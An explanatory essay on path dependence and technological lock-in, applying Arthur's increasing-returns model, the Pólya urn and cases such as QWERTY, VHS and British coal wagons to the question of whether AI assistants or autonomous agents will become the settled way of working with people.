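# Path dependence and early windows for steering technology, and whether AI's ways of working with people are still open to choice

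## Assistants, agents and the argument for steering early

Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of past events and not only on present conditions. Economists and historians use the idea to explain why some technologies stay in use long after the reasons for choosing them have gone. Early users attract later ones, suppliers and training courses follow, and a rival that might have served as well never catches up. The QWERTY keyboard is the textbook example, though a contested one. Such a process can end in lock-in, where adopters keep choosing the leading technology and small incentives no longer change that. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a paper on AI risk, distinguishes between the two, using path dependence to explain how history narrows a course of development and lock-in to explain why a particular choice becomes hard to reverse. A technology can therefore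 be path-dependent and still open to change.

Whether AI's ways of working with people are still open to choice has become a practical question, because those ways are changing. An interaction paradigm is a settled way of dividing work between a person and an AI system, such as asking and answering, or delegating and reviewing. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the chat window became the usual form of AI for the general public. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, call this one of the sharpest turns toward a single interaction paradigm in recent computing history. During 2026, chatbot companies have been selling agents, which take on a task and carry it out. Some people want to slow or redirect this change, and they suspect that a modest effort now would achieve more than a large one later.

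### Who sets the goal, who chooses the steps, who approves

An AI assistant responds to a person who still chooses and carries out the steps of a task. An AI agent receives a goal, then chooses and carries out the steps itself with tools such as a web browser or a program that edits files. Product labels don't reliably distinguish the two. OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, the September 2026 announcement of the company's personal AI product, describes dots both as "always-on agents" and as a "proactive assistant". A better way to classify such products is by who sets the goal, who chooses the steps and who approves the actions.

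Take a software fault. A shop's website charges some customers sales tax twice, and a programmer has to put it right.

With an assistant, the programmer is involved in every step. The programmer pastes the code into a chat window and asks what is wrong. The assistant answers that two functions both add the tax and suggests deleting a line. The programmer decides whether to believe this, opens the file, deletes the line and runs the tests. Refunds now come out wrong, so the programmer returns with another question.

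With an agent, the programmer types an instruction to fix the double charge and waits. According to Naru News' *An AI agent has the same kind of brain* (2026), an explainer for general readers, the language model writes a request in a fixed format, the surrounding program carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose its next request. In the shop's case, the agent would find the two functions, edit one, run the tests, detect the refund problem, fix that too and return the finished change. The model may be the same one that answered questions in the chat window, but the system now runs the loop of acting and checking the result, which the programmer used to run.

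The mixed form keeps the agent's loop but lets the user veto its actions. Manual mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The programmer accepts or refuses the proposed deletion, then the test command, and so on.

| | Assistant | Agent with step-by-step approval | Agent |
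|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The person | The person | The person, sometimes only in outline |
| Who chooses the steps? | The person | The system | The system |
| Who approves actions? | The person, by carrying them out | The person, one at a time | The system, except for actions the person has reserved |

The main difference between assistants and agents is in the middle row. The top row used to have an obvious answer, since a person always set the goal, but recent products have complicated it. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a price cut on a television the user bought weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user hadn't asked for a refund, and the system chose that goal from a general brief. Other agents complete purchases. Caplan (2026), in *How I'm Using AI Agents*,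 reports that agents researched and booked train tickets, whereas an assistant would have listed the trains and left the booking to the traveller.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a finer scale, with five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It follows one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, through all five roles, using the same model, tools and computer each time. The operator does the research, and the agent suggests search terms and code completions. The collaborator splits the plan with the agent and can take over the agent's share at any time. The consultant can comment and ask for changes but cannot take over. The approver hears from the agent only when it needs a password or a signature on something consequential. The observer has an activity log and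 an off-switch. An assistant belongs at the operator's end of this scale. Because the same system can work with a user in any of these roles, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, also covers an older scale by Morris and colleagues that ties autonomy more closely to capability. On that scale, higher levels of autonomy become possible as AI systems grow more general. This is partly compatible with treating autonomy as a design choice, because capability limits how much a designer can delegate and the designer chooses within that limit. But the older scale makes it natural to expect delegation to spread as models improve, whatever people prefer.

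The mixed form's record so far is discouraging, though it seems an obvious compromise. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company grants that most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but it also infers that many people approve them by reflex. Feng and colleagues had called this danger "rubber stamping" at least a year earlier. Anthropic's answer is auto mode, now the default on several plans, in which a second model reviews the actions in the person's place. The company adds that auto mode users on its business plans ship about 25% more code changes, though busier programmers may be more likely to turn the mode on.

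### Advisers and autonomous agents

*Two Models for Agentic AI*, by the economist Acemoglu (2025), is the best-known statement of the choice. It was a March commentary for Project Syndicate, reprinted in the Gulf Times. It contrasts "AI as adviser", which gives recommendations fitted to the individual and leaves the decision to a human, with "autonomous AI", which decides on the human's behalf. Acemoglu calls both kinds agents, but by the three questions above, the adviser is an assistant.

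He gives three replies to the objection that autonomous systems might decide better, save time and prevent errors. First, people learn and find purpose by making decisions, including imperfect ones. Second, an industry that mainly pursues autonomous systems will automate more jobs, which he thinks would end any hope of widely shared prosperity. The third reply, which he considers the most important, concerns bargaining. Suppose a buyer's agent is trained to accept only the lowest feasible price. A seller can often persuade a human buyer to pay more, because most people lack the nerve to hold out or worry about their reputation. Neither constraint applies to the agent, so a seller with no other customer gives in. Once every firm has such an agent, each negotiation becomes a game of chicken in which neither side swerves. An AI adviser might recommend the same hard line, but a person would still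 choose whether to take it.

The bargaining argument depends on the agent being able to act without consulting its owner. An agent's threat to walk away from a deal is less credible if its owner must approve the decision first. The argument therefore counts much more against full delegation than against agents in general, provided that the owner reviews the decision before approving it.

Others who want assistants to prevail worry more about safety and oversight. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in its October 2024 report *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* that agents pursuing complex goals without human intervention could cause more serious accidents, help scammers, blur responsibility for harm and let users' skills fade. The campaign site Keep The Future Human opposes systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous all at once, and proposes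 controllable "Tool AI" instead. Other people find delegation useful, including Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, a technology reporter and former sceptic who was won over by a dot's unprompted observations. Feng and colleagues also note that when the material is too complex for users to follow, their interventions may add errors. Assistants can cause some of the harms that critics attribute to agents. Ghosh and colleagues blame chatbots for deskilling, since a single fluent answer hides the intermediate steps that a spreadsheet or a list of search results leaves open to inspection. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, adds that a system which only supports decisions can still compromise a person's autonomy, because whoever controls it arranges the options. Loss of skill is therefore a concern with both assistants and agents. The risk of accidents distinguishes them better,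 because an assistant's bad advice has no effect until somebody acts on it.

### The argument for steering early

Acting now on a preference for one paradigm requires a further reason. The reason usually given resembles a passage that the design studio Big Medium quotes in *The Shape of the Thing*: every organisation that finds a good way to use AI sets a precedent for the others, and the window for shaping the technology "may not last long". The full argument for early steering needs six premises.

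1. More than one interaction paradigm is workable.
2. Adoption reinforces whichever paradigm leads.
3. That reinforcement is not yet decisive.
4. A push within reach of small actors can change which paradigm wins.
5. We can tell now which outcome is better.
6. The result lasts long enough to matter.

The conclusion is that small actors, such as a research group, a foundation or a start-up, should push now for the paradigm they prefer. This conclusion depends on every premise, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

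Steering is possible only if more than one paradigm is workable. Delegating to AI might become so cheap and reliable that hardly anyone still chooses the steps by hand, in which case early steering would have made no difference. Feng and colleagues showed that one system can fill five roles, so engineers can build the alternatives. Their demonstration does not show that people will keep using them, and the 97% approval rate gives reason to doubt the alternative that relies on user approval.

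Without reinforcement, there would be no hurry to steer, because users would choose each year based on the merits of the options at the time. A push in 2026 would fade, and a push in 2036 would work just as well. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of chat logs, provides some evidence of reinforcement in individuals. It finds that people's ways of using a chatbot are closely tied to a few early attempts. But this is individual habit, and for a paradigm to pull ahead through adoption, one person's use must also make it more attractive to the next person.

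The third premise fails if the leader's advantage has already grown too large. Small pushes then come too late, and only a discontinuity, meaning a technical or market change that cancels much of that advantage, would reopen the choice. The fourth premise can fail even while the window is open, because large companies may be the only ones able to steer. When Anthropic changes a default setting, or OpenAI turns on dots for its enterprise customers, many people start working in a new way without having chosen it. A foundation with a grant programme has no comparable way to change how people work.

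Being wrong about the fifth premise is worse than being wrong about the others, because a successful push for the wrong paradigm does harm, while the other mistakes mostly waste effort. Critics of the industry disagree about which paradigm to push for. Acemoglu wants advisers in place of autonomous systems, while Ghosh and colleagues want task-specific tools in place of general chatbots, so a campaign that kept agents from replacing the chat assistant would please Acemoglu but dismay Ghosh and colleagues. As for the last premise, if a new kind of model reopens the choice in 2028, the effect of a campaign that succeeded in 2026 will have lasted two years.

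If each of the six premises has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all six are true is about 26% (0.8⁶). An attempt at steering may still be worthwhile if it takes few resources and could bring a large benefit, but confidence in each premise doesn't justify the same confidence in the conclusion. The third and sixth premises are also in tension. Strong reinforcement makes a victory last, as the sixth requires, but it also ends the contest sooner, which makes the third less likely to hold. The argument therefore works best for a technology whose feedback is powerful and has only just begun.

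### Vendor, standard and paradigm

"Lock-in" can refer to three different things in this debate, and evidence about one often passes for evidence about another.

Vendor lock-in ties a user to a company. Someone whose saved passwords, custom rules and record of past work are stored in ChatGPT would lose time and information by moving to a competitor. Lock-in to a technical standard ties many companies to a shared rule, such as a protocol that separately built agents use to exchange messages. Paradigm lock-in ties people to a way of dividing the work. A firm that has reorganised its jobs around delegating and reviewing might change its supplier every year yet never go back to having its staff do the steps themselves.

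Loosening one of these ties can leave another in place or even tighten it. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) urges researchers to resist agents that large platforms control and to build agents that answer to the user, perhaps running on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. If researchers succeeded, the platforms would be weaker, but people would delegate as much as before, possibly more, because they would have better reason to trust their agents. Similarly, an open protocol makes suppliers easier to replace, but it also makes agents in general more useful because each one can reach more services. If customers move freely between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that is therefore good evidence against vendor lock-in, but almost no evidence about whether the agent paradigm is still open to challenge.

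## How increasing returns let small early events decide between technologies

All three kinds of lock-in start when past adoption makes a technology more attractive to the next adopter, a feedback economists call increasing returns to adoption. W. Brian Arthur (1983) built the standard model of how this feedback lets minor events determine which technology wins, in *Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Four leading journals rejected the paper over six years, as Arthur recounts in *Increasing Returns*, before it appeared as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). The model bears on three premises of the argument for early steering: adoption reinforces the leader, the reinforcement is not yet decisive, and a small push can still change the result.

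### Where increasing returns come from

Not every technology has increasing returns. In Arthur's example, Norway has a limited number of good sites for hydroelectric dams, so each new dam costs more than the last and oil keeps part of the energy market. These are diminishing returns, the usual case in economics textbooks.

Increasing returns can arise among producers or among users, as Puffert, an economic historian, explains in a survey of path dependence. Producers learn as they make more of something, so its cost falls or its quality rises. Users can also benefit directly from each other. For example, a railway gains when neighbouring lines have the same track gauge, because trains can run straight through. Arthur put most weight on learning from use. Supersonic aircraft, for instance, improved quickly once designers had experience of them in the air. Kattuman and Lewis (2007), in *A Diagnostic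 for Lock-in*, add word of mouth and the lower costs of large-scale operation as sources of increasing returns.

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, named three conditions that together locked in the typewriter keyboard. The first was technical interrelatedness, as a typewriter was worth little to an office without a typist who knew its layout. The second was economies of scale, because a typing system became cheaper to run as more typists and offices adopted it. David called the third "quasi-irreversibility of investment", meaning that people can't easily recover what they have put into a choice. For example, a typist who had memorised one layout would have struggled to unlearn it.

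QWERTY's early lead was small. By David's estimate, the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and rival makers soon offered more sensible layouts. Touch typing arrived late in that decade, and its teachers adapted it to QWERTY from the beginning. Over the following years, changing a keyboard became cheaper for manufacturers, while retraining became more expensive for the growing number of typists. Manufacturers therefore fitted the machines to the typists, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival designs added QWERTY as an option.

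### Two technologies and two kinds of adopter

The model leaves out most of this detail and keeps the feedback. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time, as their old machines wear out. Each must choose immediately, takes whichever technology has the higher payoff at that moment, and keeps it. Half of them, the R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B. The two types arrive in random order. The payoffs below come from Puffert's adaptation of the 1989 article.

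| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | 10, plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A | 8, plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter of B |
| S-type | 8, plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A | 10, plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter of B |

At first, everyone follows their own taste. An R-type who arrives first would get 10 from A and 8 from B, so they take A. An S-type who comes next would get 8.1 from A and 10 from B, so they take B.

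If A has 45 adopters and B has 20, the next S-type would get 12.5 from A and only 12 from B, so it chooses A despite preferring B. In general, an S-type chooses A when 8 + 0.1*n*<sub>A</sub> is greater than 10 + 0.1*n*<sub>B</sub>, where *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of earlier adopters. This means A's lead, *n*<sub>A</sub> − *n*<sub>B</sub>, must be more than 20. At exactly 20 the S-type is indifferent, but counting that tie as a choice of A simplifies the arithmetic. From then on both types choose A, each choice adds to the lead, and A is locked in. The same happens to B when it leads by 20.

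The order of arrival can therefore change the outcome even when the people and their preferences stay the same. In a group of 100 R-types and 100 S-types, if the first 20 to arrive are all R-types, A reaches its threshold and all 200 people end up with A. If the first 20 are all S-types, all 200 end up with B. If the two types alternate, neither technology ever leads by more than one adopter, and the market splits evenly.

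### What a small push is worth

Until one technology is 20 ahead, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability. Mathematicians call this a random walk, and they call the two thresholds absorbing barriers because the walk cannot turn back after reaching either. The contest is like two gamblers who start with 20 chips each and make fair one-chip bets until one runs out.

Because the bets are fair, A's average final lead must equal its current lead, *d*. The contest ends with a lead of +20 or −20, so if A's chance of winning is *p*, its average final lead is 20*p* − 20(1 − *p*). Setting this equal to *d* gives *p* = (20 + *d*)/40. With no lead, A wins half the time. If a campaign recruits five extra adopters of A before anyone else arrives, A's chance rises to 25/40, or 62.5%. A lead of 10 raises it to 75%.

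In this model, one extra adopter raises a technology's chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points at any time before lock-in, whether the market has had ten adopters or ten thousand, and has no effect afterwards. The window closes when one technology's lead crosses a barrier, and the timing varies greatly. Contests last 400 adopters on average, but about 9% are over within the first 100 and about 6% are still open after 1,000.

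The effect of a subsidy changes just as abruptly. Suppose a foundation pays 0.5 to everyone who chooses A, starting when neither technology leads. S-types now switch to A once it is 15 ahead, and R-types stay with A until B is 25 ahead, so A's chance is again 62.5%. But if B already leads by 50, R-types gain 3 more from B than from A and S-types gain 7 more, so the same subsidy changes nobody's choice. It would have to exceed 3 to win back the R-types and 7 to win over the S-types as well. For A to survive without help, the foundation would have to keep paying until A led by 20, which would take 70 consecutive adopters of A.

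Arthur drew two lessons for governments. One is that trying to keep both technologies in balance puts policy on a "razor-edge", since small subsidies won't revive the loser and large ones will drive out the winner. The other is to tilt the process at the outset, which he thought especially effective when events were already moving towards the preferred technology. The payoff table supports this, since persuading an S-type to take A requires a subsidy of just over 2 when the technologies are level, but just over 0.5 when A leads by 15.

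Weakening the feedback may not undo lock-in. *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories* (Dolfsma and Leydesdorff, 2009) describes simulations in which lock-in usually survived even when the strength of the network effect changed by orders of magnitude. This is partly because the lead keeps growing after lock-in. When A is 5,000 adopters ahead, S-types would still choose it even if the bonus per earlier adopter fell to a hundredth of its original size. At a lead of 50, the same fall would reopen the competition.

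The distance to each barrier is the strength of the natural preference divided by the bonus per earlier adopter, which with the numbers in the table is 2 divided by 0.1, or 20. If the bonus were 0.0001, the barriers would be at 20,000. Five extra adopters would then raise A's chance from 50% to only 50.0125%, and the average contest would last for 400 million adopters. Weaker feedback therefore keeps the contest open longer but reduces the effect of a small push. If the AI market is still open because its feedback is weak, a small push won't do much there.

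### The Pólya urn, where early choices count for more

Timing itself matters in a different model, the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, returns it along with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. As a model of adoption, the urn describes people who each copy a randomly chosen earlier adopter.

The red share eventually settles, but nobody can predict at what level. Kattuman and Lewis give Pólya's result that, starting from one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely. The average of the possible final shares always equals the current share, so it is easy to calculate the effect of adding a ball. One extra red ball at the start raises red's expected final share from 1/2 to 2/3, and its chance of ending with a majority from 50% to 75%. If the urn already holds 50 balls of each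 colour, one extra red ball raises the expected share only to 51/101, or about 50.5%, and the chance of a majority to 54%.

The models differ because adopters in the random walk respond to the size of the lead, while adopters in the urn respond to shares. An evenly split market in the random walk is therefore as open after a million adoptions as it was at the start. In the urn, each new ball is a smaller fraction of the total, so a small push has less influence the later it comes, even though there is no barrier to cross. A hundred extra adopters in an evenly split market of a million would move the expected final share by 0.005 percentage points.

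The urn also doesn't have to end in monopoly. Kattuman and Lewis chose it partly because they think a dominant firm with several smaller rivals is more common than a pure monopoly. If the feedback is stronger, so that the leading colour attracts more than its share of new balls, one colour can take over completely. David had this stronger version in mind for QWERTY.

Which model fits AI better is an empirical question, and the answer affects how much the size of the market matters. If people mostly copy each other in proportion to current use, a small campaign can do little now that millions of people use chatbots and agents, even if neither paradigm is ahead. If one paradigm's lead over the other is what matters, users' behaviour is more informative than their number, and the window stays open as long as people who prefer the trailing paradigm keep choosing it.

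### Four properties of the outcome

Arthur introduced his results with an island where cars have just arrived. Drivers may use either side of the road, and each side becomes safer as more people choose it. Everyone will end up on one side, but a dog running into the road on the first morning might determine which. He identified four properties of such contests, which are easiest to see by comparison with a contest that has diminishing returns. The payoff table describes such a contest if each earlier adopter subtracts 0.1 instead of adding it. R-types then abandon A when it gets more than about 20 ahead, so its lead always shrinks again. The barriers reflect the random walk instead of absorbing it. After 10,000 adopters, A's share is between 49.9% and 50.1%.

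The most obvious difference is predictability. Under diminishing returns, a forecaster who knows all the payoffs and that the two types are equally common can predict an even split. Under increasing returns, the same forecaster can predict that one technology will take the whole market, but not which one.

The second property is inflexibility, meaning that when returns increase, a small tax or subsidy has no effect after lock-in. When returns diminish, a small tax or subsidy always affects some later choices, because it moves the barriers that the lead keeps returning to.

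The third is non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if chance events average out, so that different histories lead to the same result. Under diminishing returns the process is ergodic, so an unusual run of R-types at the start makes no lasting difference to market shares. Under increasing returns, such a run may decide the outcome. Arthur defined "historical small events" as whatever lies outside the observer's knowledge. They need not be inherently random, and in the model they are the dates on which people's old machines wear out.

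The last property, possible inefficiency, means that the winner may not be the better technology. In the payoff table above, neither technology is better for everybody, so a win for A disappoints only the S-types. In a second table in the 1989 article, one technology is worse for everyone in the long run but can still win. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, dispute that such mistakes would survive in real markets.

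When small early events can decide between technologies, a technology's success doesn't prove that it was the better one. Arthur suggested that petrol cars overtook steam cars in North America because one or two petrol designs were temporarily better between 1896 and 1898, and large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to petrol. He thought steam might have been preferable if it had been developed equally. By the same reasoning, if most people delegate their work to AI agents in 2035, that alone won't prove whether delegation was the better paradigm. Arthur acknowledged that it remained to be shown whether his theoretical results applied to any part of the real economy.

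### How well the assumptions fit AI products

The model's results depend heavily on three assumptions: nobody owns or promotes the technologies, adopters don't look ahead, and each adopter makes a single choice that can't be reversed.

Arthur's model assumes that nobody owns the competing technologies, which fits AI products badly. He excluded patented and proprietary methods because their owners can manipulate the price. Nobody owns the idea of delegating to a machine, but companies own most of the products through which people try it, and they can change default settings or sell below cost to win early users. Such promotion makes new adopters more likely to favour one side. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix on the model's mathematics, gives a formula for unequal numbers of the two types of adopter. If 55% of arrivals favour A and 45%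 favour B, with the barriers still at 20, A wins about 98% of the time. Five extra early adopters of B then raise B's chance from about 2% to about 5%, compared with a rise from 50% to 62.5% when the sides are even. Even a modest imbalance therefore removes most of the effect of a small early push. This is a serious problem for the fourth premise, because the industry is now promoting agents heavily.

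The model's assumption that buyers lack foresight also fits AI badly, though it is harder to say in which direction this skews the results. A firm deciding whether to reorganise around agents will consider what its suppliers and competitors are likely to use in three years. David thought expectations could magnify a small lead, since a system may win merely because buyers expect it to. Arthur later found that rational expectations about other people's choices can make lock-in more likely. Confident forecasts that agents will take over may therefore help make that happen, and they cost much less than a subsidy. But foresight can also make buyers cautious. In the model, buyers must choose as soon as their old equipment fails, whereas a firm that expects AI products to improve with use can let others adopt them first.

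The assumption that each adopter makes a single irreversible choice fits individuals worst. The same person can ask a chatbot one question and delegate the next task to an agent, then cancel both subscriptions at the end of the month. In the model, each product also stays the same after purchase, whereas AI companies keep changing products that people already use. A lead among individual users can disappear quickly, because a rival can win over existing users as well as new ones. An irreversible choice is more plausible for a firm that has reorganised its jobs around delegation, because the reorganisation is an investment much like the typists' training on QWERTY. For AI, irreversibility probably depends less on buying a product than on what people and firms change to use it.

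A fourth assumption is that the benefits of adoption keep rising without limit, and it affects whether one technology has to win. Arthur noted that two technologies can share a market if learning eventually runs out and the payoffs level off. They can also share it if they suit different conditions. In cotton spinning, ring frames and the older spinning mules coexisted into the 1920s because the ring worked well with only a narrow range of cotton grades, while the less efficient mule could handle more. Similarly, people could use agents for tasks whose results are easy to check and assistants for the rest, where they would keep control of the steps.

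## When lock-in is a mistake, and when it can be corrected

A technology that takes the whole market isn't necessarily the wrong one, even if chance put it ahead. Someone who happens to part their hair on the left one morning may do so for life and lose nothing by it. The example comes from Liebowitz and Margolis, economists whose 1995 critique of Arthur and David divides path dependence into three degrees. The degrees differ in whether the outcome is worse than some alternative, and whether anyone could have known this in time.

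The two home video formats of the 1970s, VHS and Betamax, can illustrate all three degrees of path dependence. If the formats were equally good and VHS won by luck, the path dependence would be first-degree, which does no harm. If Betamax later proved better in ways that early buyers couldn't have foreseen, the path dependence would be second-degree, because people would regret the outcome but had chosen sensibly given what they knew. If most buyers preferred Betamax from the start, and bought VHS only because each wrongly believed that the others wanted it, the path dependence would be third-degree, because a better outcome was within reach and people failed to take it.

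Liebowitz and Margolis count only the third degree as a market failure. They call such an error "remediable", and to show that one exists, a critic must identify a feasible remedy whose benefits exceed all its costs, including the cost of organising the change. Their central claim is that remediable errors are rare, because anyone who foresees a better outcome can profit by bringing it about.

### Arthur's second payoff table

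The dispute began with a table in Arthur's 1989 article, which Liebowitz and Margolis reproduce in *Path Dependence* (1998). In the table, everyone has the same preferences, but the payoff from technology B rises more with each adoption than the payoff from technology A.

| Earlier adopters of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 20 |
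| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 34 |

The first adopter gets 10 from A and 4 from B, and takes A. The second would get 10.1 from A and 4 from B. After 100 adoptions of A, the next adopter would get 20 from A and 4 from B. B would overtake A after 30 adoptions, but nobody ever adopts it. The order in which adopters arrive makes no difference, so this is lock-in without path dependence in the strict sense.

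Whether A is a mistake depends on the size of the market. If each person's payoff stays as it was on the day they adopted, as Arthur intended, A and B give the same total payoff for 61 adopters. For 100, A gives 1,495 and B gives 1,885.

An owner of B could prevent the mistake by selling below cost. The first buyer needs a discount of 6 to match the 10 available from A, the second needs 5.7, and the twentieth needs 0.3. These discounts add up to 63. From the 22nd buyer onwards, B is worth more than A and the owner can charge for the difference, which comes to 948 over the rest of the first 100 buyers. Waiting makes this strategy more expensive. If A already has 50 adopters, it offers the next person 15, so B's owner must give 37 buyers discounts totaling about 207. The strategy would still be profitable if another 100 buyers were coming.

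If A has an owner too, both owners can offer discounts, but B's owner can afford more because B creates more value in total. Liebowitz and Margolis put the limits at 1,450 for A and 2,090 for B, using payoffs that rise in steps of ten adopters, though B's steps add up to only 1,750. Where nobody owns a technology, they suggest that a firm could develop a version it can own, or that users could agree to adopt the better technology together.

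Buyers' own foresight may also help. Suppose everyone's payoff keeps rising as others join, as with a telephone network. Buyers who know the table and expect 100 adopters can all choose B from the start. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that this is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody would gain by switching alone. But if each buyer expects the others to choose A, choosing A is an equilibrium too, so knowing that B is better isn't enough unless buyers also trust one another to choose it.

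The profit argument therefore works only if somebody knows B's potential, can finance the early losses and can stop imitators from taking the later profits. Liebowitz and Margolis observe that Arthur's argument works only if the technology that is worse at first gains more from adoption, and that there is no general reason to expect rival technologies to differ in this way. Some laboratory evidence favours the critics. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that the economists Hossain and Morgan ran market experiments in 2009 and found no case in which participants stayed with an inferior product. It is harder to tell how often real markets meet either set of conditions.

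### Was QWERTY the wrong keyboard?

David wrote in 1985 that competition had standardised typewriters on "the wrong system". His main evidence was the rival to QWERTY that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. According to US Navy experiments in the 1940s, typists who retrained on it became efficient enough to repay the cost of retraining within ten days of returning to full-time work. If that was true, employers could easily have profited from retraining their typists but had failed to do so for decades.

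The experiments don't support so large a gain. *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (Lewin, 2001), a largely favourable review of Liebowitz and Margolis's work, describes their flaws. Dvorak owned the patent and was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies when it ran the trials. His earlier experiments had no control group and compared students of different ages and abilities. In 1956 Earle Strong ran a more careful experiment for the US General Services Administration and concluded that retraining typists on the Dvorak layout would never pay for itself.

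Dvorak may still have some advantage over QWERTY. Puffert reports that the ergonomic studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite put it at 2 to 6% at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates about 10%. Somebody who types for two hours a day would save roughly 12 minutes at 10%, but less than two and a half minutes at 2%. If retraining took 50 hours, they would need about 250 working days to recover the time at 10% and 1,250 at 2%. Beginners have nothing to unlearn, but they would still find QWERTY on almost every keyboard they used.

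Liebowitz and Margolis add that firms with many typists would have switched if the gains had been large. But David had already argued that an employer has little incentive to pay for a skill that workers can take to another job. That could explain why firms would pass up a modest gain, but hardly one that repaid the cost of retraining in ten days.

None of this shows whether choosing QWERTY was a mistake. QWERTY became the standard in the 1890s, about forty years before Dvorak's patent, so nobody could have chosen his layout then. The relevant rival was the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that spell over 70% of English words. Tests of the Dvorak layout don't show how the Ideal would have performed. QWERTY's dominance may well be path-dependent, but the evidence for a remediable error is weak.

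### VHS overtook an early leader

Betamax is the other famous supposed victim of lock-in, although it had an early lead. Sony launched it in 1975, more than a year before JVC released VHS. According to *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992), Betamax accounted for 58% of all the Betamax and VHS machines made by the end of 1977. VHS accounted for 60% of production in 1978 and 80% in 1984.

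Cusumano and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to alliances and factories. Sony prepared for mass production before inviting partners, refused to build machines for other brands and turned away Hitachi in 1975. JVC supplied Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi, and let its partners help refine the design. JVC's parent, Matsushita, could make 100,000 machines a month in 1978, compared with 65,000 for the entire Betamax group.

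Playing time mattered as well. The first Betamax recorded for one hour and the first VHS machine for two. Sony caught up within five months, but then the American company RCA asked Matsushita for a machine that could record a football game. Matsushita's engineers took two months to reach four hours, which Sony didn't exceed until 1979. Liebowitz and Margolis consider this advantage decisive. They think VHS always offered the better combination of picture quality and playing time, because its larger cassette held more tape. Cusumano's team thought neither format had more than a passing advantage in features.

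Either way, the case is a poor example of lock-in to an inferior product. In four tests, *Consumer Reports* preferred the VHS picture twice and the Betamax picture once, and found no difference once. The film-rental feedback that Arthur had emphasised did help to drive Betamax out of the market, but rentals only took off in the 1980s, when VHS was already ahead.

Betamax's lead was also small compared with the demand to come. Manufacturers had made about 1.1 million machines in the two formats by the end of 1977, and 29.5 million in 1984 alone. Park (2004), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization*, simulated alternative histories of the American market and found no critical mass beyond which a format's success became irreversible. An early lead in AI products may be similarly fragile if most of their eventual users haven't yet settled into a way of working.

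### Coal wagons, railway gauge and reactors

British coal wagons are a better candidate for a mistake that could have been corrected. Railways carried coal in small, outdated wagons until the mid-twentieth century, long after larger ones were available. According to Puffert, the historian Peter Scott estimated that modern wagons owned by the railways would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24% a year.

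*Path dependence and Britain's "coal wagon problem"* (Scott, 2001) identifies highly fragmented ownership as the obstacle to replacing the old wagons. Collieries and other firms owned many of them, and the law obliged railways either to carry them at set rates or to compensate the owners. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone. Society stood to gain from replacement, but no single company could collect enough of the gain to justify the investment. The wagons were replaced only after the government nationalised the railways and the mines.

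Van Vleck, an economist, argued in 1997 that small wagons made sense because they spared coal merchants expensive deliveries by road, and Liebowitz and Margolis accepted that account. Scott later presented evidence that few coal users benefited from small deliveries. Even so, his 24% return doesn't quite prove a third-degree error, because he didn't estimate what it would have cost to change the law and the pattern of ownership. Puffert still sees a failure of both markets and institutions. Coordination was costly because of rules that Parliament could change, so it would be odd to treat that cost as fixed.

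Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is closer to an honest mistake. The most common gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches, comes from a mining tramway near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson had worked. Stephenson used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for other railways. Rivals for the Liverpool and Manchester contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert reports that many engineers today would prefer a broader gauge but don't think conversion would be worth the cost.

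Railways have had more trouble from having several gauges than from having a narrow one. Early companies built for local traffic and didn't foresee long-distance networks, so North America had six widely used gauges by the 1870s. Its railways then cooperated on a common standard, much as Liebowitz and Margolis would predict. Spain's network had grown large before the benefit of matching its neighbours became clear, and an estimated cost of $5 billion has deterred conversion.

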